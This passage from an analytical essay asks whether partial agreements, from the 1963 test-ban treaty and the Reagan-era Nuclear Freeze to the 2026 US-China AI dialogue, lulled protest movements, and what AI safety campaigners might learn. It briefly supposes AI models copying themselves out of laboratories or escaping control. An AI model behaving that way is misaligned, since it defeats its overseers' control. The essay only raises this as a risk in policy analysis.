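| January–November 1984 | Reagan calls for compromise and wins re-election | The Freeze supports his opponent, Walter Mondale |
| March 1985 | Arms talks resume | Activists continue to lobby Congress |
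| Late 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the treaty | The Freeze merges with SANE |

This time, there is good evidence that officials hoped to quiet the movement. Maar quotes a 1982 memo in which James Cicconi, an assistant to the White House chief of staff, warned that unless the administration adopted "freeze language" it would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part of the freeze movement." Another aide, Red Cavaney, advised against deriding the movement's supporters, since many held their views on moral grounds. The White House set up a group to answer the Freeze in public, and Reagan told those protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you."

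Reagan's friendlier words did not stop the movement at first. He made that remark in April 1982 and announced the new talks in May, but the Central Park rally and the state votes came later. He also undercut his message. In the fall of 1982 he claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire."

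Later that month Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles before they reached the United States. Critics called it "Star Wars." The physicist Edward Teller had written to him the previous July that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. Maar thinks the Freeze never recovered from the proposal. Forsberg agreed that it had "somewhat pacified" the movement, because Reagan now seemed to share its wish to be free of nuclear weapons. But she noticed that no local groups formed to demand missile defense, and thought most Americans doubted it would work. The House still passed the freeze resolution less than two months after the proposal.

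Other people probably left because they felt defeated. Forsberg said that the MX vote "just tore up the freeze movement," since some representatives had supported both the freeze and the missile. The movement suffered further setbacks when American missiles arrived in Europe and when Reagan defeated Mondale, who had endorsed the Freeze but not made it a major issue. In September 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, which made an agreement with its leaders look less attractive. News coverage also fell sharply after 1983. Peterson says the Freeze's loose structure left it unable to withstand the administration's attacks.

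The extent of the decline is also uncertain. Cortright, SANE's director at the time, writes that its membership kept rising after 1984. He had an interest in saying so, but he would also have known the figures. In *Peace Movements and Policy* (2024), he argues that activists turned from large demonstrations to local work and lobbying after the 1982 rally, so crowds are a poor measure of their activity. They helped to cut the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50. When the United Nations held another special session on disarmament in New York in 1988, 60,000 people demonstrated, less than a tenth of the crowd in 1982. But that demonstration took place six months after the treaty, so it cannot show how far participation had fallen before the treaty.

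An official response without a treaty may therefore have weakened the movement, but this is a poor test because the movement was defeated at the same time as its supporters were reassured. The superpowers held no talks on nuclear arms during most of 1984, so supporters who felt reassured were relying on Reagan's promises. Still, the decline was slower than after the 1963 test ban, when the American campaign collapsed within months. The Freeze had won none of its demands when it began to shrink, and it shrank over several years while its activists kept lobbying. This is consistent with a signed agreement having a stronger effect than talks and promises, though the Vietnam War soon kept the earlier movement from recovering, and nothing similar happened in the 1980s.

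The Freeze merged with SANE in November 1987 to form SANE/Freeze, which became Peace Action in 1993. Forsberg hoped that the many local groups would be better prepared for the next wave of protest and that politicians could no longer deflect them with "lip service."

### How much the Freeze influenced Reagan

For one class of weapons, the 1987 INF Treaty went well beyond a freeze. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It also let each country inspect the other's missile sites, whereas Khrushchev had never offered more than three inspections a year for a test ban.

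Wittner gives the Freeze and its European counterparts much of the credit for Reagan's turn to arms control. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms agreement earlier presidents negotiated. In the fall of 1983 he told Secretary of State George Shultz that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue," he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, later told Wittner that the White House had thought the Freeze threatened its weapons program in Congress and possibly Reagan's re-election.

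Griffith (2025), reviewing *Dreams for a Decade*, Stephanie Freeman's history of antinuclear activism, thinks such accounts exaggerate. The Reagan administration never accepted a freeze. It put hundreds of new missiles in Europe and then traded them away to get rid of the Soviet ones, which threatened Western bases. Reagan had called for on-site inspections since 1978. Peterson adds that as early as 1945 Reagan belonged to a group that favored abolishing atomic weapons, and that he hoped a buildup would lead the Soviet Union to accept deep cuts.

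The timing is also evidence against crediting the American campaign with the treaty's central idea, eliminating the missiles. Reagan proposed this in November 1981, three months before most of the national press noticed the Freeze. European protesters have a better claim to credit. Reagan recalled, in a passage quoted by the History News Network, that Haig wanted early talks partly because support for unilateral disarmament was growing in Europe. Many observers thought Reagan made the offer to stall negotiations, since the Soviet Union seemed certain to refuse to give up missiles it had already deployed.

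The offer led to a treaty only after Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. He met Western campaigners often and said that his new approach had incorporated the demands of antiwar organizations. This was useful to say to Western audiences, but his advisers also described the movement's influence on him. Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade* argues that activists and leaders together moved the superpowers from limiting nuclear weapons to reducing them.

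The Freeze probably changed what Reagan could say in public and made it politically harder for him to avoid negotiations, but it had much less influence on what his negotiators asked for. Many campaigners did not see even that much influence. Cortright recalls speaking at a conference of the German Greens soon after the treaty, where he found activists glum and unsure what to make of it. They had failed to keep the missiles out in 1983 and considered their campaign a failure, although the governments had now agreed to remove all of them.

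## Whether AI agreements could have the same effect

The United States and China reached several agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) in the autumn of 2026, at about the time Americans began to hold coordinated protests against the technology. If the 1963 treaty helped shrink the American test ban movement, these agreements might also shrink the new campaign. The agreements are much weaker than the treaty, though, and the campaign is much smaller than the one SANE and Women Strike for Peace led.

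### What the two governments put in writing

President Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed guardrails for AI in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). On September 20, a few days before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out American export controls on chips, probably the most contentious AI issue between the two countries.

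Both governments published statements after the summit, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents." "Superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any person, but Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use his term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese statement calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue."

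Apart from the name, the two texts match closely, so the dialogue and the channel are the best documented of the year's agreements. But both agreements commit the governments only to talk. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid or a model that copied itself out of a laboratory might qualify, but the published wording doesn't specifically cover either case.

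*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes the one-page Chinese statement as light on details and says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought this emphasis on regular contact between officials might make the relationship more durable.

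Bessent described the dialogue more fully in New York on November 10. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. Sharing these methods could become useful. In 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to compare ways of detecting nuclear tests, and the testing moratorium began a few months later. But sharing test methods does not oblige anyone to withhold a model that fails a test. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) also points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

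### What officials reported from Shenzhen

The evidence is weaker for the stronger-sounding agreements attributed to the Shenzhen meeting of November 19. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

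The other reported agreement concerns weapons. Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first, broader version would prevent a drone from choosing its own target, while the second might allow this if a person had ordered the operation.

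China's public account of the meeting confirms neither agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control." The only joint decision it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. A longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), adds that Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as a field for closer cooperation. Neither report mentions minimum guardrails or military uses of AI.

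Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately, since Xi's remark about human control is compatible with the military pledge and official summaries of such meetings leave a lot out. But when only one side has publicly described a promise, the other can easily interpret it differently later. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

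| Agreement | Evidence | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Statements by both governments | None |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Statements by both governments | None |
| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Trump's interview | Unknown, since he gave no definition |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Bessent's interview | None; it would restrict a use of AI |

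Nothing in the table limits how capable a model may become, how much computing power a company may use or how fast it may work. The American action that week most likely to slow anyone's AI development was a set of chip restrictions imposed outside any agreement. On November 16, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. The purpose was to stay ahead of China. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

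The September statements promised another session of the dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether that session took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could still put the Shenzhen promises in writing.

### How much pressure there is to relieve

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that a growing number of prominent people in technology and politics called for stricter regulation of AI in the weeks before the September summit. According to Meyer, such disputes among influential people make mass protest possible, but the protests seem to have been small so far.

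On October 20, 2026, about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's San Francisco office and called for a pause in AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules for it. They were part of a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). The organizer was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched in August to press for federal AI legislation.

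A rough calculation puts this in proportion. If all 50 places had attracted as many people as San Francisco, the total would have been about

50 × 24 = 1,200

people. The San Francisco rally took place on a Tuesday at an office outside the city center, so other crowds may well have been larger. With ten times as many people at each place, the total would have been 12,000. On its first day in 1961, Women Strike for Peace brought out 50,000 women in 60 cities, or more than 800 per city. Irreplaceable's youth doesn't explain the difference, since Women Strike for Peace was also new, although it could draw on several years of campaigning by other groups.

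When the 1963 treaty was signed, the anti-nuclear movement had tens of thousands of active supporters who could leave. AI campaigns probably have few regular marchers to lose, so the greater risk for them is that an agreement will lead sympathizers not to get involved. This would be harder to notice than the collapse of 1963-64. The closest precedent is the Student Peace Union, which seems to have run out of new recruits.

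### Comparing the agreements with the 1963 treaty

| | Nuclear testing, 1963 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American movement | Tens of thousands of active supporters | Probably a few thousand at the October rallies |
| Agreement | Ratified treaty banning tests in three environments | Two written plans to talk and two spoken promises |
| Visible harm | Fallout, which reached almost every family | Several harms, which affect different people |
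| Could that harm end while development went on? | Yes, if tests moved underground | Yes, for some of the harms |
| Pace of the technology | Years between important new weapons | Months between important new models |

The best reason to doubt that the 2026 agreements will have much effect on protest is that they are weaker than the 1963 treaty. The treaty required three governments to stop a specific activity, and other countries could check whether they had. It also gave campaigners two clear victories, when the governments signed it and when the Senate approved it. The AI agreements don't require a vote or stop any activity, and a worried parent wouldn't notice any change at home because of them.

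The closest counterpart to the AI incident channel is the hotline, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. Both are meant to prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a disaster. The hotline may have made war slightly less likely, but nobody in the test ban movement had been campaigning for one, and contemporaries who explained the movement's decline attributed it to other causes. If the hotline is the right comparison, we should expect the Washington agreements to leave the AI campaign roughly as it was.

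However, people can also stop protesting because officials seem to be managing the problem, as Meyer argues in his account of how movements decline. A regular dialogue might give that impression even if it achieves little. Trump's own remarks in 2026 have made this less likely. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that he was publicly rejecting guardrails in September while his officials discussed them with China. He attacked strong regulation again in November. Such remarks are unlikely to reassure people who want the government to restrain AI companies. Reagan similarly undercut his own conciliatory words about the Freeze, and the Freeze kept growing for months.

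The AI coalition also lacks a shared harm. Fallout came down in the rain and got into milk almost everywhere, so it worried people who agreed about little else. At OpenAI's office in October, one sign read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and another "Water For People, Not Data Centers." Others worry about losing their jobs, about children who confide in chatbots, or about machines that humans can no longer control. A town could keep its water and still lose its jobs, and neither outcome would show whether humans can control the machines.

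The AI coalition has many grievances and is hard to satisfy with one agreement, which should protect it from a collapse as sudden as that of the American anti-nuclear movement in 1963-64. But a single vivid harm makes a movement easier to build, and AI campaigners have no such harm to point to. Governments and companies could also deal with the grievances one at a time. For example, a company can cool its data centers with less water or build them far from towns. Nixon did something similar when he moved missile defense sites away from the suburbs, although that did not end the opposition at once.

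The demand for a freeze on AI partly makes up for the lack of a common harm, because people with any of these worries can support it, as they could with "stop testing." It also has the advantage Forsberg saw in the Nuclear Freeze, which is that moving an activity out of sight would not satisfy it. Its weakness is that most of its supporters might settle for less.

Because AI develops quickly, any loss of public pressure does more harm. The United States deployed its first missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads in 1970, seven years after the treaty, so a movement that had recovered by 1966 or 1967 could still have campaigned against them before they were in service. AI companies release new models every few months. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Bessent said that governments would have to deal with new areas of risk as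 the technology advanced. Rules written for the models of 2026 may therefore soon miss the most important dangers.

But fast development also makes a long lull in public attention less likely. After 1963 most people could go for months without a reminder of nuclear weapons. People use AI at work and on their phones, and they notice when it changes. If each new generation of models causes some new trouble, AI will keep returning to the news whatever agreements governments have signed. Familiarity could also reduce concern, since people who use a chatbot every day may find it hard to think of the technology as dangerous.

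### A hypothetical agreement that ends a visible harm

None of the 2026 agreements ends a harm that ordinary people can see, but a later one might. The following example, including its numbers, is hypothetical.

Suppose that in 2028 criminals are using publicly available AI models to break into hospital computers. Each year the attacks force 50 American hospitals to turn patients away. Nurses, doctors and patients' families join a campaign to halt AI development. Until then, most of the campaign's members had been people worried about human survival. The United States and China then agree that no company may release a model to the public until government testers have confirmed that it will not help with such attacks. The agreement exempts models that companies use only inside their own laboratories. Within two years, the number of hospitals affected falls to five a year.

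Suppose also that the best model inside the laboratories can complete tasks that would take a skilled person 40 hours, and that this length doubles every six months. After *m* months it is

T = 40 × 2^(m/6)

hours. Two years after the agreement, when m is 24, the model can complete tasks of 640 hours. Without the agreement it would have reached the same level.

| | At signing | Two years later, with no agreement | Two years later, with the agreement |
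|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals turning patients away each year | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Longest task for the best internal model | 40 hours | 640 hours | 640 hours |

In this example, releasing a model to the public corresponds to testing a bomb in the atmosphere, and using it inside a laboratory corresponds to testing underground. The agreement would be well worth having because it would keep 45 hospitals a year open to patients. The nurses and families could then reasonably stop campaigning, but the people worried about human survival would have lost most of their allies while the models they feared became 16 times as capable by this measure.

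An agreement to test AI models before release would remove a good part of the larger danger if that danger comes mainly from criminals who misuse public models. It would do almost nothing about very capable systems inside the laboratories, which might escape control or give their owners too much power. A rule covering those systems would require inspections of companies' data centers, so each government would have to let outsiders examine its most valuable technology. Talks over such inspections might deadlock as they did in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven.

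The example favors the lulling claim by assuming that testing before release doesn't slow development at all. In practice, a company that delayed a release would lose some income and might have less to spend on its next model. The 1963 treaty had a similar side effect, since it prevented some military research. The size of such effects would depend on how strict the testers were.

A short lull in campaigning would matter much more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons in the 1960s. The escalation in Vietnam, which would probably have drawn the peace movement away in any case, came only 18 months after the 1963 treaty was signed. With capability doubling every six months, the models in the example would become eight times as capable over the same period.

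### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Some specialists think nuclear comparisons mislead people about AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that writers have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and at least fifty other things, but that nuclear weapons have become the dominant comparison. People use it both to warn about human extinction and to call for racing ahead. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, referring to the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Because the analogy can support opposite policies, there is good reason to be careful with it.

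Gibbons is particularly concerned with who makes the decisions. In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, whereas the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic decide when to release an AI model. The harm comes later, when other people use the model for attacks or fraud. She cites two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful and improvable tool. She does find the analogy helpful for drawing attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility.

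The three governments that signed the 1963 treaty owned the bombs and could stop the tests by order. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself bind the companies that develop AI, so each government would have to pass laws or write regulations to carry it out. That would give campaigners several more chances to influence the result. The protesters in San Francisco already had two targets, since they gathered outside a company's office to demand action from Congress. But opponents would have more chances too, and companies could lobby against each rule long after public attention had moved on.

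A freeze on AI would also ask ordinary people to forgo better versions of a tool that many find useful, whereas the test ban took away nothing they used. The harm from nuclear weapons was beyond dispute after Hiroshima, and researchers could measure strontium-90 in children's teeth. The worst predictions about AI concern events that have not happened, and informed people disagree about how likely they are. Violations of an AI agreement would also be harder to detect, because a large nuclear explosion shakes the ground, while a company can develop a new model in a building that looks like any other data center. These differences suggest that a strong AI agreement would be harder to win and enforce than the 1963 treaty was.

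The historical evidence is also narrow. The treaty seems to have caused a sudden collapse of the anti-nuclear movement only in the United States, so predictions about AI campaigning based on 1963 rely heavily on a single case.

These objections are strong against treating AI policy as a branch of nuclear policy, but weaker against comparing the two campaigns. The lulling claim can hold even if AI is nothing like a bomb, because it requires only a coalition of people with different worries and an agreement that relieves some of those worries but not others. Campaigns on many subjects meet these conditions. The AI campaign clearly has the coalition, but it does not yet face such an agreement, because the promises made in Washington and Shenzhen relieve hardly anyone's worry. The risk that an agreement will lull the AI campaign seems low for now, but it would rise if governments reached a more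 concrete agreement on a visible harm, such as attacks on hospitals.

### When an effect could show

Only 16 days separate the Shenzhen summit from December 5, 2026, which is too short a time to show any effect on activism, because a group can easily go that long without holding a public event. Even in the United States in 1963, where the decline was unusually fast, Gitlin's report that demonstrations had virtually halted came about four months after the governments signed the treaty. The Student Peace Union held its last convention the following spring. An equally fast decline after Shenzhen would become visible in about March 2027.

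The September agreements have had a little more time to affect protest. The October walkout took place 25 days after the White House announced them, so they did not end protest at once. This is weak evidence about their effect, because Irreplaceable had launched in August and may already have been planning the walkout. A better test would be whether Irreplaceable's next national protest is larger or smaller, and whether people who stay away give the agreements as a reason. Without regular counts of members and crowds, a decline in AI campaigning would be as hard to date as the decline in SANE's membership.

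## What campaigners can do after an agreement

Once governments sign a partial agreement, a movement can decide whether to support it, what to ask for next and how to spend its money. AI safety campaigners will face these decisions if the promises of 2026 turn into anything more binding. Campaigners rarely get to decide whether governments sign. SANE, for example, took no part in the Moscow negotiations, which settled the 1963 treaty in less than two weeks.

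### Accepting less than the full demand

If a movement manages to block a partial agreement, its supporters keep their grievance and their reason to stay, but they may end up with nothing. A rough calculation shows how confident a movement would have to be. Count a full agreement as worth 1 and a partial one as worth *r*. Let *p* be the chance of eventually winning the full agreement after blocking the partial one, and *q* the chance after accepting it. Blocking is better only if

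p > q + (1 − q)r

If the partial agreement is worth a quarter of the full one, and the chance of getting the full one after accepting is 10 percent, the right-hand side is 0.325. Blocking the partial agreement would then be worthwhile only if it more than tripled the chance of getting the full one, to over 32.5 percent.

Opposing the partial treaty in 1963 seems unlikely to have won a comprehensive ban, which still lacked an agreement on inspections and very probably the votes in the Senate. Without the partial treaty, governments would have been free to resume atmospheric testing. The 2026 promises are worth far less than a quarter of what AI campaigners want, but opposing them would gain little, since a dialogue and an incident channel do not prevent stronger rules.

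The Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the 1963 treaty conditional on the four safeguards. Test ban groups could also have asked for something in return for their support, such as a deadline for new talks on underground testing. Their position was weaker, because SANE could hardly have threatened to oppose a test ban. Still, the White House wanted public support during the ratification campaign, and a group has more influence over officials while they need its help than after the vote. The laws needed to carry out an AI agreement might give campaigners several chances to bargain in this way.

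### How supporters react to small victories

The lulling claim is true only if a partial victory makes supporters less active. Research on other movements gives this some support, but the results are mixed.

The closest test comes from the American campaign against the death penalty. *The Power of Incremental Outcomes* (2010) examined how small gains and losses affected donations to the movement's organizations and their spending on programs. Success raised both donations and spending at first but lowered them over time. The speed of the rise and fall depended on whether the success came in a formal institution or an informal one. The study is useful because it recorded what supporters gave, whereas most studies record only what people say they would do.

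Good news about climate change also seems to reassure people. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) had 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting carbon emissions. Compared with the pessimistic message, the optimistic one left readers feeling less at risk, less distressed and less motivated to act.

A larger experiment found no such effect. Harris, Ladak and Mathur (2022), in *The Effects of Exposure to Information about Animal Welfare Reforms*, randomly assigned 1,520 Americans to read about companies' promises to buy only cage-free eggs, about the cages that egg producers use, or about traffic jams. The researchers measured opposition to animal farming on a seven-point scale. Opposition was 0.14 points higher among those who read about the promises than among those who read about traffic, with a 95 percent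 confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.35. That is consistent with a slight increase in opposition or no effect, but not with a large decrease. Only the article about cages made a statistically significant difference, raising opposition by 0.23 points.

These two experiments tested members of the public who had just read a short text, so they are weak evidence about committed activists. *Emotional reactions to success and failure of collective action* (Tausch and Becker, 2013) is more relevant. It surveyed 98 people during student protests against tuition fees in Germany, before and after the protests had produced both a success and a failure. Pride in the success made people more confident that the group could achieve things, which made them more willing to act again. Anger at the failure also predicted willingness to act. The sample was small, and the study measured intentions rather than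 actions.

Defeat does not reliably help a movement either. PsyPost's *New research sheds light on the divergent responses of protesters* describes an experiment in which news that a protest had failed made people both unhappier about belonging to the group and more determined to redouble its efforts. After the House voted to fund the MX missile, the Freeze had members who reacted in each of these ways.

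Partial victories may encourage people who already identify with a movement and reassure those who only sympathize with it. This would fit the American decline after 1963, when casual supporters left quickly and some veterans carried on. But nobody has tested this explanation within a single movement, and the studies differ in too many other ways to establish it.

### Celebrating without stopping

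Meyer sums up his advice to activists by saying that effective movements are "opportunistic, inclusive, and abiding." He says organizers should watch for moments when the public might listen, and expect most of their attempts to fail. They should bring together people of different backgrounds and politics, and keep their organizations alive when hardly anyone is interested. He also tells them to claim victory even when they win far less than they first demanded. Large coalitions always include people with extreme demands, so activists find it easier to see disappointments than successes.

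Cortright gives an example from the movement against the Iraq War. He believes the movement helped turn Congress against the occupation and elect a president who promised to withdraw. When the troops left, few activists paid much attention, and nobody organized a celebration. The mood was sadness at the deaths and regret that the movement had not stopped the invasion. Newcomers have little reason to think joining is worthwhile if a movement never acknowledges its successes.

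Meyer's advice conflicts with his own theory of why movements decline. A movement that announces a victory tells its supporters that institutions have begun to manage the problem. He calls this a paradox but doesn't explain how organizers should handle it.

Research on climate policy suggests a partial answer. Raimi (2022), writing about how small changes in personal behavior can crowd out support for stronger laws, advises campaigners to convey accurately how much a small step achieves and to present it as a step toward a higher goal. In one experiment on crowding out, 70 percent of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only option, but only 55 percent did when they could also choose to sign households up for green energy by default. In a later experiment, 60 percent supported the tax after first being asked about the green energy plan. When the researchers also explained how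 little the plan would reduce total emissions, 72 percent supported the tax, and the plan remained about as popular.

A test ban group following this advice in October 1963 might have told its members that they had helped get fallout out of children's milk, that the treaty would not stop underground tests, and that the next goal was to ban those too. This honest account might have stopped some people from assuming that the governments would finish the job, but it would have done little to retain members who cared only about fallout in milk.

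A change of government can have the same effect as an agreement. ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship* quotes the scholars Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas, who found that many members of United for Peace and Justice, a large antiwar coalition, lost interest in opposing war once a Democrat was president. The reviewer remembers the big drop coming earlier, in 2007, as Democrats turned to the next election. Either way, a movement whose supporters mostly belong to one party may lose them when that party does well. This is a practical reason to follow Meyer's advice to stay broad, although he warns that in American politics today one party's support tends to produce the other's opposition.

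### The visible harm or the underlying danger

The test ban movement drew much of its strength from a visible harm. The Freeze opposed the arms race itself, but it needed public fear of the president and new missiles to fill Central Park. AI campaigners have to make a similar choice between focusing on visible harms and opposing the AI race itself, and they disagree about which to do.

Anton Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, argued that AI safety campaigners should not try to build a mass movement. What counts as dangerous AI keeps changing, and useful policies change with it, but a movement commits itself to specific demands and tends to treat any change as betrayal. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would already have been unworkable when he wrote. Campaigners also have no visible measure of success. Road safety campaigners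 could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction go down. Leicht adds that some apparent victories could be harmful, such as companies keeping their most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them, much as nuclear tests moved underground.

Leicht also expects more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of large companies, to take over a safety movement. Politicians might then dismiss even genuine public concern as manufactured by wealthy donors. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed ban on state AI laws, which Leicht credits partly to opposition that looked authentic. He also fears that the public would blame moderate experts for the excesses of radicals.

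The nuclear record supports several of these worries. SANE shifted most of its work to the Vietnam War, and the Committee of 100 damaged the reputation of the whole British campaign. However, the demand for a comprehensive test ban stayed useful for four decades, because a nuclear test in 1996 was still recognizably the same thing as one in 1956. Limits on AI that refer to a particular model or amount of computing power may be out of date within a year or two.

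Leicht would prefer a mix of narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has campaigned for laws against sexual images of children. Suburban residents and scientists set a good precedent when they worked together, for different reasons, in the fight over missile defense. But a narrow group has no reason to continue once it gets what it wants. If governments dealt with each group's problem separately, the experts worried about human survival could be left to campaign alone.

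*The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by Transformer in 2026, makes the case for a broader base. A protest outside the AI company Anthropic's office that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men with fairly obscure signs. In a 2025 poll by the group Seismic, existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, argues that Congress will pass some kind of AI law anyway, and that whichever organized groups turn up will shape it. He sees jobs, surveillance, children's safety and data centers as symptoms of the same problem that worries safety experts, which is that a few investors and executives have too much unchecked power. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, also wants to reach people through these everyday concerns.

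Sherman's career illustrates one of Leicht's points. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him talking about people burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the language. Leicht concedes that he has no solution to the "huge epistemic gap" between AI insiders and everyone else.

Other specialists prefer to rely on expert influence inside governments and companies. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists what this had achieved by late 2025, including President Biden's executive order on AI, a British government institute that tests advanced models, and safety requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Much of this proved fragile. President Trump rescinded the order, and the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its law. A similar lack of organized public support had made President Carter's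 test ban talks fragile.

Campaigners can combine these approaches. Joseph Miller, who leads the British branch of the protest group PauseAI, points to the abolition of slavery, where members of parliament and a popular movement worked together. That campaign also survived a partial victory. Its first committee formed in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 but left slavery itself legal in the colonies. Abolitionists founded a national society against slavery itself only in 1823, and Parliament voted to end it ten years later. The campaign eventually succeeded despite a lull of about 16 years, but enslaved people suffered for longer because of the delay.

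The broader approach seems better if campaigners present each visible harm as an example of the underlying danger from the beginning. People who join to oppose a data center and hear only about data centers will probably leave when the company builds elsewhere. Those who also hear why nobody can control the AI the company is building may stay, as perhaps a few parents did after joining the test ban campaign because of fallout in milk.

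### An early attempt to measure what protest achieves

All of this assumes that protest can restrain a technology that powerful companies and governments want. In 2023 Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in several AI protests, made an early attempt to test that assumption. He looked for technologies driven by pressures similar to those behind AI, such as large companies or rivalry between states, and examined cases where a government or company had held back. For each case he estimated how much protests had increased the chance that it would do so. The table gives most of his estimates.

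| Result | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| More ambitious British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of a Harvard experiment on dimming sunlight | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt to new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's turn toward arms control | 20–40 |
| Germany's closure of its nuclear power plants | 10–30 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's turn | 5–15 |
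| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons program | 1–15 |

These numbers are Harrison's personal judgments, based on only a few hours of reading per case. His first version also mistakenly credited protest with the whole difference between 100 percent and the chance of success without protest. If a policy had a 60 percent chance without protest and protest raised it to 70 percent, this method gave an effect of 40 points instead of 10. Harrison changed the definition after a reader pointed out the error.

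Another critic argued that AI companies could spend far more on lobbying than the opponents of earlier campaigns, and that politicians consider AI much more important to national competitiveness. Harrison replied that technology companies spent no more on lobbying in total than biotechnology companies had spent defending genetically modified crops, and that some Swedish politicians had thought nuclear weapons uniquely important to their country's security. AI companies and investors have since begun spending much more. According to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, one network of pro-AI political committees had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026.

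A more basic problem is that Harrison chose cases where someone had shown restraint. A fair test would also include the many protests that failed. He also describes Reagan as moving toward a "nuclear freeze," which Reagan never accepted. The study is most useful as a list of cases worth examining properly. Harrison did so for genetically modified crops, spending 70 to 80 hours on research and surveying six historians. He concluded in 2023 that protest was unlikely to bring about a pause in AI soon, mainly because it lacked political allies, but politicians such as Senator Bernie Sanders have since taken up the subject.

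His estimates cover whether protesters won something, but not what happened to their movements afterwards. For campaigners who expect a partial agreement, the aftermath is at least as important.

### Dates for the next decision

After the Senate approved the 1963 treaty, the test ban movement had no obvious next event to prepare for. In the preamble, the three original governments said they would keep seeking an end to all tests, but they set no date. The treaty also let a third of the member countries call a conference to amend it, though each of the three governments could veto any amendment. Countries that wanted a comprehensive ban finally got such a conference in January 1991, but the United States opposed the change and no amendment was adopted.

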